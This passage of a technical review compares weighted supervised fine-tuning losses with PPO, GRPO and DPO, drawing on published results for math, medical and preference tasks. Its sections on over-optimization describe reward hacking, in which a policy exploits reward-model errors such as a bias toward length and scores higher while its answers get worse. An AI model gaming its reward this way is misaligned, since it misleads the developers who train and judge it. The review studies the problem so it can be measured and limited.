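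The target is closely related to that of RWR. By Bayes' rule,

$$\pi(y \mid \text{good}) = \frac{\pi(y)\, P(\text{good} \mid y)}{P(\text{good})}$$

which is the distribution that RWR would fit with weights $P(\text{good} \mid y)$. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the two methods would give the same policy. With limited data, conditioning has the advantage that bad text still teaches the model grammar, facts and vocabulary. Weighting must either imitate this text to some extent or learn almost nothing from it.

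Korbak and colleagues tested this during pretraining. They trained 124-million-parameter models on 3.3 billion tokens and compared ordinary training with RWR, AWR, filtering, conditioning and a loss that lowers the probability of bad text. A program scored each sentence or line for one of three faults: toxic language, personal information or badly formatted Python code.

Conditioning reduced the average toxicity score of the model's text from 0.0141 to 0.0011 and kept most of the model's general ability, measured by how closely it predicted text from GPT-3. RWR and AWR lowered toxicity only slightly and reduced general ability considerably. Filtering gave clean text but reduced general ability the most on two of the three tasks. Two separate teams therefore found that conditioning worked better than weighting on the same scored data.

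Conditioning also worked better the earlier it began. On personal information, the final score (lower is better) was 0.0013 when Korbak and colleagues used conditioning throughout pretraining, 0.0018 when they used it for the second half and 0.0023 for only the last tenth. RLHF starts after pretraining, so it cannot have this benefit, whatever loss it uses.

Korbak and colleagues judged the final models with the same programs that had scored the training data, as in the study of APA. They also tried reinforcement learning with a KL penalty as a fine-tuning method, but left it out because it did worse than supervised fine-tuning. Their results therefore help in choosing between supervised methods, but provide little evidence about PPO.

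Putting a score in the prompt cannot give a model information about good answers that are missing from its training data. Hu and colleagues prompted their model with a score of 5, about twice as high as most training scores, and got good answers. The loss does not guarantee this, because a model trained on few examples with such a high score must extrapolate.

### Variational Alignment with Re-weighting against DPO and GRPO

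Du and colleagues tested VAR on Llama models of 1 to 13 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 32 billion. They evaluated on about 8,200 conversations from the helpfulness and harmlessness data but trained on OffsetBias, a preference dataset with 8,500 examples. On the training split of the helpfulness and harmlessness data, their reward models often scored the rejected answer above the preferred one, which would have given VAR misleading weights. DPO avoids this problem because it doesn't use reward scores.

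The VAR paper reports an average gain of 7.16% over DPO. In its tables of reward scores, VAR leads DPO by an average of 6.4 points over 20 comparisons. Two of these comparisons used 32-billion-parameter models, trained with 4-bit numbers to save memory, and DPO scored below the untrained model. Without those two comparisons, the average lead is 5.0 points.

The reward model that set VAR's weights also produced these scores, so VAR had learned from its judge and DPO had not. GPT-4o, which took no part in training, is a better judge. For Llama models that had already been through RLHF, it compared new answers with the dataset's preferred ones:

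| Model size | DPO win rate | VAR win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1B | 29% | 62% |
| 3B | 66% | 74% |
| 8B | 49% | 71% |

The scoring therefore does not fully explain VAR's lead over DPO in this setting. The lead was smaller on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts, where VAR scored 10.8% and DPO 8.6%. On AlpacaEval 2.0, DPO was slightly ahead, winning 8.7% of comparisons after correction for length, compared with 8.3% for VAR.

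For online reinforcement learning, Du and colleagues compared VAR with GRPO instead of PPO:

| Model and method | Average reward score | Training time per epoch |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, GRPO | 68.2 | 174 minutes |
| Qwen2.5-3B, VAR | 67.3 | 42 minutes |
| Llama3.2-3B, SFT then GRPO | 60.3 | 188 minutes |
| Llama3.2-3B, VAR | 61.5 | 37 minutes |

VAR was 4.1 times as fast on Qwen and 5.1 times as fast on Llama, so the claim of "over 5×" holds only for Llama. VAR's times also seem to exclude scoring its training answers, which Du and colleagues do beforehand. VAR's win on Llama is weak evidence, because GRPO seems to have gone wrong there. In another table, DPO starting from an SFT version of Llama scored 69.0, almost nine points more than GRPO. On Qwen, where GRPO worked, GRPO scored slightly higher than VAR.

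### Two assumptions behind VAR

VAR's derivation assumes that answers are sampled from the reference model. If they come instead from a preference dataset with a different distribution $\mu$, weighting by $\exp(r/\beta)$ trains the policy toward $\mu \exp(r/\beta)$ rather than $\pi_{\text{ref}} \exp(r/\beta)$, up to normalization.

Suppose the reference model gives answer A probability 0.9 and answer B probability 0.1, and A scores 1 while B scores 0. At $\beta = 1$, the RLHF optimum gives A a probability of 0.96. If the dataset contains A and B equally often, weighted SFT reduces A's probability to 0.73. Although the weights favour A, the expected score falls from 0.9 to 0.73 because the reference model was already better than the data. Multiplying each weight by $\pi_{\text{ref}}/\mu$, where $\mu$ is the probability that the data's source would write that answer, would correct this, but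 preference datasets rarely record $\mu$.

When the data are better than the model, the same mistake helps, because the model learns from better answers than it would have generated. This is probably what happened when VAR raised the pretrained Llama3.1-8B from 37.7 to 62.1. Plain SFT on the same answers would also have raised the score, but the tables of reward scores don't include it, so we can't tell from them how much the weights contributed.

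VAR also assumes that answers to other prompts in the same batch can be used to estimate the normalizer $Z(x)$, although this can make the reward cancel out of the weight. Du and colleagues defend the estimate by showing that its variance falls as the batch grows from two answers to eight. But each term in their formula includes the probability of a whole answer, which is usually tiny, and an estimate that stays close to zero has low variance even if it is inaccurate. The true $Z(x)$ is an average of $\exp(r/\beta)$, so it cannot be smaller than the lowest value of $\exp(r/\beta)$.

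Batch size hardly affected the final models, whose average accuracy on four benchmarks was 67.5 with two answers per batch and 68.4 with eight. VAR may be robust to errors in its weights, or the weights may matter little once the developers have selected good answers. Training with every weight set to 1 would distinguish these explanations.

### Direct Advantage Regression against PPO and RLOO

DAR comes closer to a fair test of the theory because it trains on fresh answers. He and colleagues used Qwen2-7B, starting from an SFT model, and had the much larger Qwen2-72B-Instruct grade four answers to each prompt. GPT-4-Turbo then compared the results with the SFT model on 1,000 test prompts per task. Each figure is the win rate of a method's best checkpoint, averaged over three seeds:

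| Method | Summaries | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on stored pairs | 67.2% | 81.3% | 77.9% |
| DPO on fresh pairs | 78.5% | 89.8% | 83.6% |
| PPO | 65.9% | 72.9% | 82.2% |
| RLOO | 80.2% | 88.3% | 84.6% |
| SFT on the best of several fresh answers | 98.1% | 88.3% | 84.4% |
| DAR | 98.3% | 92.7% | 85.8% |

DAR did best on every task, as rated by a judge that had not supplied the training scores. Its large margin over PPO is unconvincing, though, because PPO did worse than DPO trained on stored pairs in two of the three tasks, and He and colleagues acknowledge that they never obtained a PPO policy that performed well on all three datasets. They tuned PPO's settings only on the helpfulness data and built its value network as an extra output on the policy.

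RLOO is a better standard for comparison. It is a form of REINFORCE that uses the mean score of the other answers to a prompt as the baseline, so it has negative weights but no value network. DAR beat it by 4.4 points on helpfulness and 1.3 on harmlessness. DAR's 18-point lead on summaries is harder to interpret, because its summaries averaged 250 characters and RLOO's 162, and a judge may prefer a summary that includes more. On helpfulness, DAR's answers were slightly shorter than RLOO's, so length cannot explain its lead there.

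On summaries, SFT on the best fresh answers matched DAR within the margin of error, so DAR's exponential weights and reference term made no visible difference. They may have improved results on the helpfulness task.

He et al. also continued training Qwen2-7B-Instruct, a finished chat model, using a 70-billion-parameter reward model trained on human preferences. On MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation, the model scored 8.40 before training, 8.50 after RLOO and 8.53 after DAR. Both methods' scores varied by about 0.07 between runs, so the 0.03 difference is too small to separate them. They did not run PPO because their earlier results with it had been poor.

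Weighted SFT can compete with a policy gradient on human preferences when it trains on fresh answers, but it still requires sampling and scoring them.

### Exploiting errors in the reward model

A policy can raise its score by exploiting the reward model's errors while its answers get worse, a problem known as over-optimization or reward hacking. Weighted SFT on stored answers seems less prone to this than PPO because it can only change how often the model gives the kinds of answers in its data, which people or existing models wrote. PPO keeps training on new samples from the changing policy, so the policy can learn to exploit an error by writing text unlike anything in the dataset.

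Suppose a model's answers to a prompt are normally distributed in length, with a mean of 200 words and a standard deviation of 50, and the reward model mistakenly adds 1 point for every 50 words. Weighting stored answers by $\exp(r)$ moves the mean to 250 words and leaves the spread unchanged. More training passes over those answers don't change the best fit. If each round instead uses fresh answers sampled from the latest policy, the mean rises to 300 words in the second round and 700 in the tenth.

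The protection therefore comes from the fixed data and disappears when the developer refreshes them. A penalty for moving away from the reference model can replace it. PPO with a KL penalty of 1 would stop at 250 words, as would DAR with its reference coefficient $\alpha$ set to 1. But He and colleagues used $\alpha = 0.005$ in their main experiments. In this example, that value would let the mean reach about 10,000 words if we ignore the cap on DAR's weights. The limit on answer length and the short training probably restrained their policy more than the penalty did.

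Even with stored answers, the weighted loss itself offers no protection, because its target is the same policy that PPO is trained toward. At $\beta = 0.1$, the target in the example has a mean of 700 words after one round. The only reason training cannot reach that target is that the longest of 1,000 stored answers would have about 360 words.

Some of the measured lengths fit this account. In Du and colleagues' experiments on Llama3.1-8B, VAR kept answers about as long as those of the SFT model, while DPO made them about twice as long. When a user asked how to look up how much gas a car can hold, the VAR model recommended the owner's manual or the manufacturer, and the reward model scored this answer 31.7. DPO's answer was several times as long, with digressions on liquefied gas and air pollution, and scored 60.8. VAR had trained on this reward model's scores but did not pick up its bias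 toward longer answers. In He and colleagues' experiments, the drift toward longer answers returned when SFT was repeated on the best of a set of fresh answers. This produced summaries of 409 characters, two and a half times as long as RLOO's. GPT-4-Turbo preferred them to the SFT model's summaries almost every time, so either the extra detail was useful or this judge is also biased toward length.

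### Measurements against an independent judge

Measuring over-optimization is hard because it takes many human judgements. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the human judges with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 comparisons and trained smaller "proxy" reward models on them. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against the proxies with PPO and with best-of-n sampling, which draws $n$ answers from the SFT model and keeps the one the proxy scores highest.

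Best-of-n is a useful stand-in for reward weighting because it leaves the model unchanged and only selects among its existing answers. If selection were safe, the gold score should have kept rising. But with both methods it rose at first and then fell. Gao and colleagues fitted the gold score with these curves, where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy and $a$ and $b$ are constants that differ between the two methods:

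$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{PPO}} = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

At equal KL divergence, best-of-n had improved more than PPO but had also over-optimized more. At equal proxy scores, the two methods looked much more alike. PPO at first needed a higher proxy score to reach the same gold score, but its gold score peaked higher. Reweighting a model's own answers therefore doesn't prevent over-optimization, and in this experiment it also led to a somewhat smaller peak improvement in gold score than PPO.

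Best-of-n limits how far selection can move answers from the model's original distribution. The KL divergence is about $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which is 0.6 for four answers, 5.9 for 1,000 and 10.0 for 60,000. A dataset with four answers per prompt therefore leaves little room for selection to exploit errors in the reward model, whereas PPO can keep moving as long as training continues. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a KL penalty had the same effect as stopping PPO early and did not improve the gold score at a given KL distance, though they warn that this result may depend on their settings.

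Training on fixed data does not always prevent over-optimization either. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined DPO and similar losses, using GPT-4's judgements in place of a gold score. Win rates followed the same curve that Gao and colleagues had fitted to PPO, and correcting for length did not remove the decline. However, these losses lower the probability of rejected answers, which can raise the probability of answers that are not in the data. Weighted SFT with positive weights cannot over-optimize in this way.

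The amount of preference data may matter more than the choice of loss. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, studied a simplified model in which the true scores of different answers are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$. They proved that a policy which learns about these scores only from $M$ comparisons, and stays within a KL divergence of $K$, can improve the true score by at most

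$$\sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K,\; \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

where $p$ is the fraction of answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The bound holds whatever loss the developer uses. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, moving further from the reference model cannot raise the bound and only adds opportunities to exploit errors. More data help slowly. With $p = 1$, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises the useful limit on $K$ from about 8 to 15 and the greatest possible improvement by about 38%.

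Aouad and colleagues ran experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. They selected among 600 stored answers per prompt, using best-of-n and a method they call policy tilting. A simplified form of this law, $\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}$, fitted the results closely. The independence assumption is unrealistic, since a real reward model generalizes from one answer to similar ones, but the close fit suggests that the assumption does not distort the overall pattern.

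These measurements cover PPO, DPO and best-of-n selection among a model's answers, but not models trained with AWR, VAR or DAR. A direct test would train one model with one of these three methods and another with PPO, using the same proxy reward model, and track the gold score throughout training. Until someone runs that test, the best-of-n results are the best guide, and nothing in them suggests that a reward model unsafe under PPO would be safe with a weighted loss.

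## Whether weighted demonstrations can match reinforcement learning

The strongest claim for supervised training is that well-weighted demonstrations, with no sampling or reward signal, can match reinforcement learning. Most papers on weighted SFT test only whether it beats ordinary SFT, which can be much easier. In *PriFT*, Wang, Salzmann and colleagues (2026) used ordinary SFT to train the open model Qwen3-8B-Base on 100,000 solutions to mathematics problems, and its average accuracy on five benchmarks fell from 29.9% to 23.2%. A weighted method could beat that score by lowering accuracy less, without improving on the original model.

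DFT, iw-SFT, anchored SFT and PriFT can test the stronger claim because they need only demonstrations. Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning and Group Fine-Tuning both score the model's own answers during training, so they cannot test it.

### DFT, PPO and GRPO on one small model

Wu and colleagues compared DFT with reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small model specialized in mathematics. The demonstrations were 100,000 problems with worked solutions. Each score is the average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks, with 16 attempts per problem:

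| Training | Who wrote the training answers | Verifier? | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 15.92 |
| SFT | People or other models | No | 18.01 |
| DFT | People or other models | No | 31.58 |
| DPO | The base model, before training | Yes | 23.20 |
| SFT on right answers | The base model, before training | Yes | 23.97 |
| DFT on right answers | The base model, before training | Yes | 35.43 |
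| PPO | The current model | Yes | 28.66 |
| GRPO | The current model | Yes | 32.00 |

DFT reached 31.58 without sampling or a reward signal, 2.9 points above PPO and 0.4 below GRPO. Another table in the same paper gives 30.67 for DFT on demonstrations, so the 0.4-point gap with GRPO means little.

In the run with the highest score, 35.43, the base model wrote four answers to each of 100,000 questions, and a verifier kept the correct ones, about 140,000 in all. This is rejection sampling with DFT's weights, so the score does not support the strongest claim. It suggests that a developer may be able to sample once, before training, instead of throughout.

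The table also separates the effect of the weights from that of the data. DFT's weights add 13.6 points when training on demonstrations and 11.5 when training on the model's own correct answers. Switching from demonstrations to those answers adds 6.0 points under SFT and 3.9 under DFT.

### How strong the PPO and GRPO runs were

Wu and colleagues tested DFT on mathematics with five models but compared it with PPO and GRPO on only the smallest. They tried four learning rates for SFT and DFT, and DFT beat SFT at every one. They don't describe tuning the learning rate for PPO and GRPO, which was $10^{-6}$, a fiftieth of DFT's. They also don't say how many steps the PPO and GRPO runs lasted, so these runs may have ended while the models were still improving.

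GRPO sampled four answers per question. If the model solves a question 1/8 of the time, all four answers are wrong 59% of the time and the question provides no signal. With 16 answers, that falls to 12%. But four can be enough, since Xiong and colleagues got large gains from four answers to each of 1,024 prompts per round.

Wang and colleagues' results help check these baselines, because they used the same small model, benchmarks and number of attempts. After ordinary SFT, they ran DAPO, the variant of GRPO with a higher upper clipping limit, for only 100 steps. The 1.5-billion-parameter model went from 17.8 to 32.2, about level with the best weighted SFT in their experiments (32.7). Qwen3-8B-Base went from 23.2 to 42.7, which was 3.5 points above the best weighted SFT (39.2). DAPO also had about 17,000 additional problems and a verifier, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the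 loss.

Wu and colleagues measured 40.1% for the untrained 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math on Math500, a sample of the MATH problems, but the same untrained model scored 63.2% on MATH in the experiments that trained on wrong answers alone. Prompt format and sampling settings probably account for most of the difference, so some of the gain from any training here may come from learning to respond properly to the test's format.

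### Progressive sharpening

DFT can raise average accuracy without teaching the model anything new. The benchmarks are run at temperature 1, so each token is drawn with the probability the model gives it. Suppose a solution requires the right token at 200 places, and the model gives that token a probability of 0.99 at each. The model then writes a correct solution 13% of the time. If training raises the probability to 0.999, the success rate rises to 82%, although the right token was already the model's first choice at every place. Greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, would have produced the solution without any training.

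DFT's feedback loop sharpens predictions because a token's weight rises as the token becomes more likely. Wang and colleagues sorted the tokens of 64 held-out medical answers into five groups by their probability before training. During DFT, the groups that started highest quickly approached a probability of 1, while the lowest moved towards zero. SFT produced a much weaker version of the same pattern.

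PriFT addresses this by taking the weights from a frozen copy of the starting model. The simplest version, PriFT-prob, multiplies each token's loss by the probability that this copy gives it. Keeping the weights fixed changes the result of training. Suppose 60% of demonstrations continue a text with "wedding" and 40% with "party", and the starting model gives these words probabilities of 0.5 and 0.25. Multiplying each share by the starting probability gives 0.30 and 0.10, so PriFT-prob trains the model towards choosing "wedding" 75% of the time and "party" 25%. DFT, which takes its weights from the model being trained, would eventually make it choose "wedding" every time.

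PriFT-mass uses the frozen copy to decide which tokens to train on. It adds up the starting probabilities of the demonstrated token and every token no more likely than it. If the total is at least 0.5, the demonstrated token gets weight 1, and otherwise it gets weight 0. In the earlier example, the demonstration contains "Therefore", which has a probability of 0.2, while "So" has 0.7. The total for "Therefore" excludes "So" and comes to 0.3, so PriFT-mass doesn't train on it. A token with a probability of 0.3 still gets weight 1 if no other token is more likely.

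Wang and colleagues also reran DFT and anchored SFT (ASFT). The table gives average accuracy, then the share of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts:

| Training | Qwen2.5-Math-7B: average | In 16 attempts | Qwen3-8B-Base: average | In 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.0 | 64.1 | 29.9 | 66.4 |
| SFT | 23.5 | 55.5 | 23.2 | 55.0 |
| DFT | 35.9 | 53.9 | 36.4 | 57.4 |
| ASFT | 35.9 | 60.9 | 35.0 | 62.3 |
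| PriFT-prob | 39.7 | 68.6 | 36.7 | 63.8 |
| PriFT-mass | 40.7 | 69.6 | 39.2 | 65.6 |

On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DFT beat SFT by 12.4 points on average, but it solved slightly fewer problems in 16 attempts than SFT did and ten points fewer than the untrained model. Sharpening would produce this pattern. With the weights frozen, the model recovered the lost problems and solved some more. Over three runs, PriFT-mass averaged 39.8 and DFT averaged 36.3. On two of the other models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and DeepSeekMath-7B, DFT had a slightly higher average, but PriFT again solved more problems in 16 attempts. On Qwen3-8B-Base, no method solved as many problems in 16 attempts as the untrained model.

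Wang and colleagues' results on code fit the same explanation. They used greedy decoding for code, where sharpening alone should not help, and DFT scored below SFT on both models they tried (42.2 against 43.9, and 40.1 against 42.5). The change of task may also have contributed. Wu and colleagues found DFT ahead on code, by 62.3 to 57.6, with a 7-billion-parameter coding model. Testing the SFT models on mathematics at a lower temperature would show how much of DFT's advantage comes from sharpening. Reinforcement learning also sharpens predictions, so PPO and GRPO would need the same test.

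DFT's gains over SFT also vary with the model's ability before training. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, DFT outscored SFT by about 13.5 points on the two Qwen mathematics models, 8.3 on DeepSeekMath-7B and 1.4 on LLaMA-3.2-3B, which could solve almost none of the problems beforehand.

### Factual questions

Wu and colleagues report that DFT did worse than the base model on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions from real users. The base model answered 31.24% correctly, compared with 36.62% after SFT and 30.14% after DFT.

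DFT makes only very small updates on the few tokens that carry a fact the model has not learned, because the model assigns them low probability. If the model gives the right year a probability of 0.01, DFT's update on it is a hundredth of SFT's, while tokens the model already predicts fairly well get much larger updates.

This explains why DFT failed to improve, but not why it lost 1.1 points, since its update on a right answer never makes that answer less likely. The drop probably comes from updates on other tokens, which change the same parameters. It could also be noise, as there is only one score for each method.

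A small experiment by Wang and colleagues suggests that unlikely tokens carry much of what a model needs to learn about facts. They trained LLaMA-2-7B on 10,000 medical questions. Training on the half of the tokens that were least likely under the starting model gave an average accuracy of 35.7%, compared with 30.6% for the most likely half and 33.4% for all tokens. Yet weighting every token by its probability under that model, which favours the likely ones, gave 35.8%. On this task, a token's probability seems to be a poor guide to its value in training.

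### One weight per answer

When Wu and colleagues gave each answer a single weight, as in DFT's derivation, the model scored 15.75, compared with 15.92 before training.

Such weights are tiny and extremely uneven. If every token has probability 0.9, a 100-token answer gets about 38,000 times the weight of a 200-token answer, so the model learns little from anything but the shortest and most predictable answers in each batch.

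Wu and colleagues then tried the geometric mean of the token probabilities as the weight, which removes the effect of length. Both answers in the example get a weight of 0.9. Weights this similar make the loss almost the same as SFT's, and the score was also close, at 17.21 compared with 18.01 for SFT.

DFT's gain on mathematics must therefore come from favouring likely tokens over unlikely ones *within* an answer. The policy-gradient argument does not cover that choice, so even benchmark results that are good evidence for DFT are only weak evidence for the argument.

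### iw-SFT at 66.7% and at 17.6%

Qin and Springenberg report that importance-weighted SFT reached 66.7% on AIME 2024. The paper on Proximal SFT gives iw-SFT 17.6% on the same competition. The two tests had little else in common:

| | Qin and Springenberg | *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct |
| Demonstrations | About 1,000 selected reasoning traces | About 45,000 long traces |
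| Ordinary SFT | 56.7% | 22.1% |
| iw-SFT | 66.7% | 17.6% |

Ordinary SFT also scores far lower in the second test, so most of the 49-point difference comes from the models and data. iw-SFT scored 10 points higher than SFT in one test and 4.4 points lower in the other.

Even the gain on AIME 2024 is uncertain, because the test has 30 problems and the difference between 56.7% and 66.7% is only three of them. The model card by Qin and Springenberg also compares iw-SFT with s1.1-32B, the stronger of two SFT models with about as much training data. iw-SFT trails it on AIME 2025 (53.3% to 60.0%) and MATH500 (94.8% to 95.4%), and leads narrowly on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions (64.1% to 63.6%). The card lists DeepSeek-R1, which learned to reason through reinforcement learning, at 79.8% on AIME 2024. But R1 started from a different model and used far more data, so its score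 can't show whether iw-SFT matches reinforcement learning.

DFT did even worse in the Proximal SFT test, scoring 10.7%, below the untrained model's 11.3%. Wu and colleagues found the opposite on a similar set of traces, where DFT averaged 38.19 over their five benchmarks and SFT averaged 29.16.

The limits on answer length may explain the conflict. The traces run to as many as 8,000 tokens. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* allowed 10,240 tokens per answer in its tests, while the standard limit used by Wu and colleagues was 4,096, which would cut off many answers from a model that had learned to write that much. Long reasoning also depends on tokens to which the model at first assigns low probability, such as "wait" and "alternatively", which introduce a check or a new approach. DFT learns such tokens slowly. A model that does not learn to reason at length would compare poorly with one that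 does when the limit is high, but better when it is low. The starting models also differed, so this explanation is a guess.

### Better demonstrations or better weights

Changing the demonstrations can help as much as changing how they are weighted. In that last experiment by Wu and colleagues, the traces came from DeepSeek-R1, and ordinary SFT on them scored 29.16 instead of 18.01, slightly more than PPO's 28.66. But R1 had learned through reinforcement learning, and a verifier had removed the wrong answers. The student model needed neither sampling nor a reward signal because both had already been used to produce the data.

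Wang and colleagues saw the same thing with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. SFT on solutions written by an earlier Qwen mathematics model averaged 40.1, well above DFT's 35.9 on their usual dataset. Solutions from a related model contain fewer tokens to which the student assigns low probability, so the weights have less to correct. PriFT-prob still added 6.6 points.

Weighting did not make up for unsuitable data. When Wang and colleagues trained the same model on 7,400 school-level problems from GSM8K, SFT scored 9.5, DFT 15.7 and PriFT-mass 18.8, all below the 21.0 the model scored before this training.

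### Anchored SFT against reinforcement learning on medical questions

Zhu and colleagues, who added a KL penalty to DFT to stop the model drifting, made the other direct comparison with reinforcement learning. They trained LLaMA-2-7B on 10,000 multiple-choice medical questions and averaged its accuracy over three medical tests:

| Training | Average accuracy | Training time, hours |
|---|---|---|
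| None | 31.4 | – |
| DFT | 26.0 | 0.5 |
| iw-SFT | 33.0 | 8.3 |
| SFT | 33.4 | 0.5 |
| ASFT | 42.0 | 0.6 |
| GRPO | 32.5 | 51.2 |
| DAPO | 42.3 | 21.6 |

ASFT matched DAPO in 3% of the time. Wang and colleagues later trained the same model on 100,000 of these questions. ASFT scored 42.4, PriFT-mass 42.0 and SFT 33.5, so a second team has confirmed ASFT's advantage over SFT.

GRPO and DAPO scored ten points apart, so the result depends heavily on which reinforcement learning method ASFT is compared with. If GRPO had been the only one, ASFT would have seemed far better than reinforcement learning. Even DAPO might be able to score higher, since this is a single comparison on one older model.

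Multiple-choice questions are also the most favourable case for demonstrations. A verifier checks only whether the model picked the right option, which the demonstration already states, so the match reward is close to the verifier's reward. In mathematics, a verifier also accepts correct solutions that look nothing like the demonstration, and a preference model can reward an answer that nobody has written.

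The KL penalty helped less with mathematics. On Qwen2.5-7B, Zhu and colleagues got the following averages over five benchmarks:

| Demonstrations | SFT | DFT | ASFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 16.7 | 27.8 | 28.8 |
| 30,000 | 19.9 | 27.7 | 27.2 |
| 100,000 | 19.2 | 26.0 | 30.5 |

DFT got slightly worse with ten times the data, which fits the idea that the model drifts further the longer it trains. With 100,000 demonstrations, ASFT led by 4.5 points. When Wang and colleagues reran both methods, however, ASFT and DFT had the same average on one model, and DFT was ahead on the other. In those reruns, ASFT's penalty more consistently increased the number of problems the model solved in 16 attempts.

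Zhu and colleagues found that ASFT had almost no advantage over ordinary SFT on code. LLaMA-2-7B averaged 27.0 with ASFT, 26.4 with SFT and 19.8 with DFT, which was below the model's starting score of 20.3.

### Human preferences

None of these experiments compares weighted demonstrations with PPO on human preferences. Wu and colleagues trained on the highest-rated answers in UltraFeedback, a preference dataset, but they tested the resulting models only on code.

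The nearest test is in *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning*. Proximal SFT (PSFT) puts demonstrations into PPO's clipped loss, with every advantage set to 1. The update on a token stops once its probability is 28% higher than in a recent copy of the model, and training refreshes that copy every few steps. The PSFT team trained Qwen3-4B-Base on the preferred answers in UltraFeedback and then ran DPO on the pairs, with a larger Qwen model as the judge:

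| Training | AlpacaEval, corrected for length | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 12.2% | 17.9% |
| PSFT | 11.8% | 11.4% |
| SFT, then DPO | 17.0% | 26.5% |
| PSFT, then DPO | 23.3% | 36.4% |

PSFT was no better than SFT on demonstrations alone, but it was a better starting point for learning from comparisons. On each test, the gain from DPO was also larger than the difference between PSFT and SFT, which suggests that the rejected answers contained information that the preferred ones lacked.

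*RLSR* (2025) takes the opposite approach and turns demonstrations into a source of reward. The model writes its own answers, and the reward for each comes from the SFT data. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, this method won 26.3% of comparisons on AlpacaEval, against 21.0% for SFT on the same dataset. Sampling therefore helped even without new judgements from a person or verifier. A comparison with DFT or PriFT instead of ordinary SFT would test the supervised claim more directly.

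### When reinforcement learning follows

A better supervised loss is worth most if its advantage survives the reinforcement learning that usually follows. Wang and colleagues gave each of their models the same 100 steps of DAPO. The last column gives the difference, before DAPO, between the share of problems a model solved in 16 attempts and its average accuracy:

| Model and first stage | Average before | Average after | Gain | Solved in 16 attempts minus average |
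|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, SFT | 17.8 | 32.2 | 14.4 | 32.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, DFT | 31.4 | 35.2 | 3.8 | 22.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, PriFT-prob | 31.4 | 38.6 | 7.3 | 32.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, PriFT-mass | 32.7 | 39.0 | 6.3 | 31.8 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, SFT | 23.2 | 42.7 | 19.5 | 31.8 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, DFT | 36.4 | 39.6 | 3.3 | 21.1 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, PriFT-prob | 36.7 | 46.2 | 9.6 | 27.1 |
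| Qwen3-8B-Base, PriFT-mass | 39.2 | 47.7 | 8.4 | 26.4 |

On the smaller model, DFT's lead over SFT shrank from 13.6 points to 3.0. On the larger one, DFT went from leading by 13.1 points to trailing by 3.0. PriFT-mass stayed ahead on both, but its lead fell by more than half.

For both models, the four starting points rank in the same order in the last column as they do by their gains from DAPO. DFT had made the model's answers more alike, which left fewer problems with both right and wrong answers for DAPO to learn from. Models with low averages also have more room to improve, so variety may not be the whole explanation.

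The other two teams also found that their methods outperformed SFT after reinforcement learning. On the medical questions, ASFT led SFT by 8.6 points before DAPO and by 3.9 afterwards. On six mathematics benchmarks, PSFT began about a point behind SFT with both Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama3.1-8B-Instruct. After 100 steps of DAPO-style reinforcement learning, it was about a point ahead (53.3 to 52.4 with Qwen and 41.8 to 40.5 with Llama).

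Zhu and colleagues also ran DAPO with no supervised stage, which averaged 42.3 on the medical tests. Running SFT first lowered the average to 40.2, while running ASFT first raised it to 44.1. On this task, training on demonstrations before reinforcement learning helped only when the supervised loss kept the model near its starting point.
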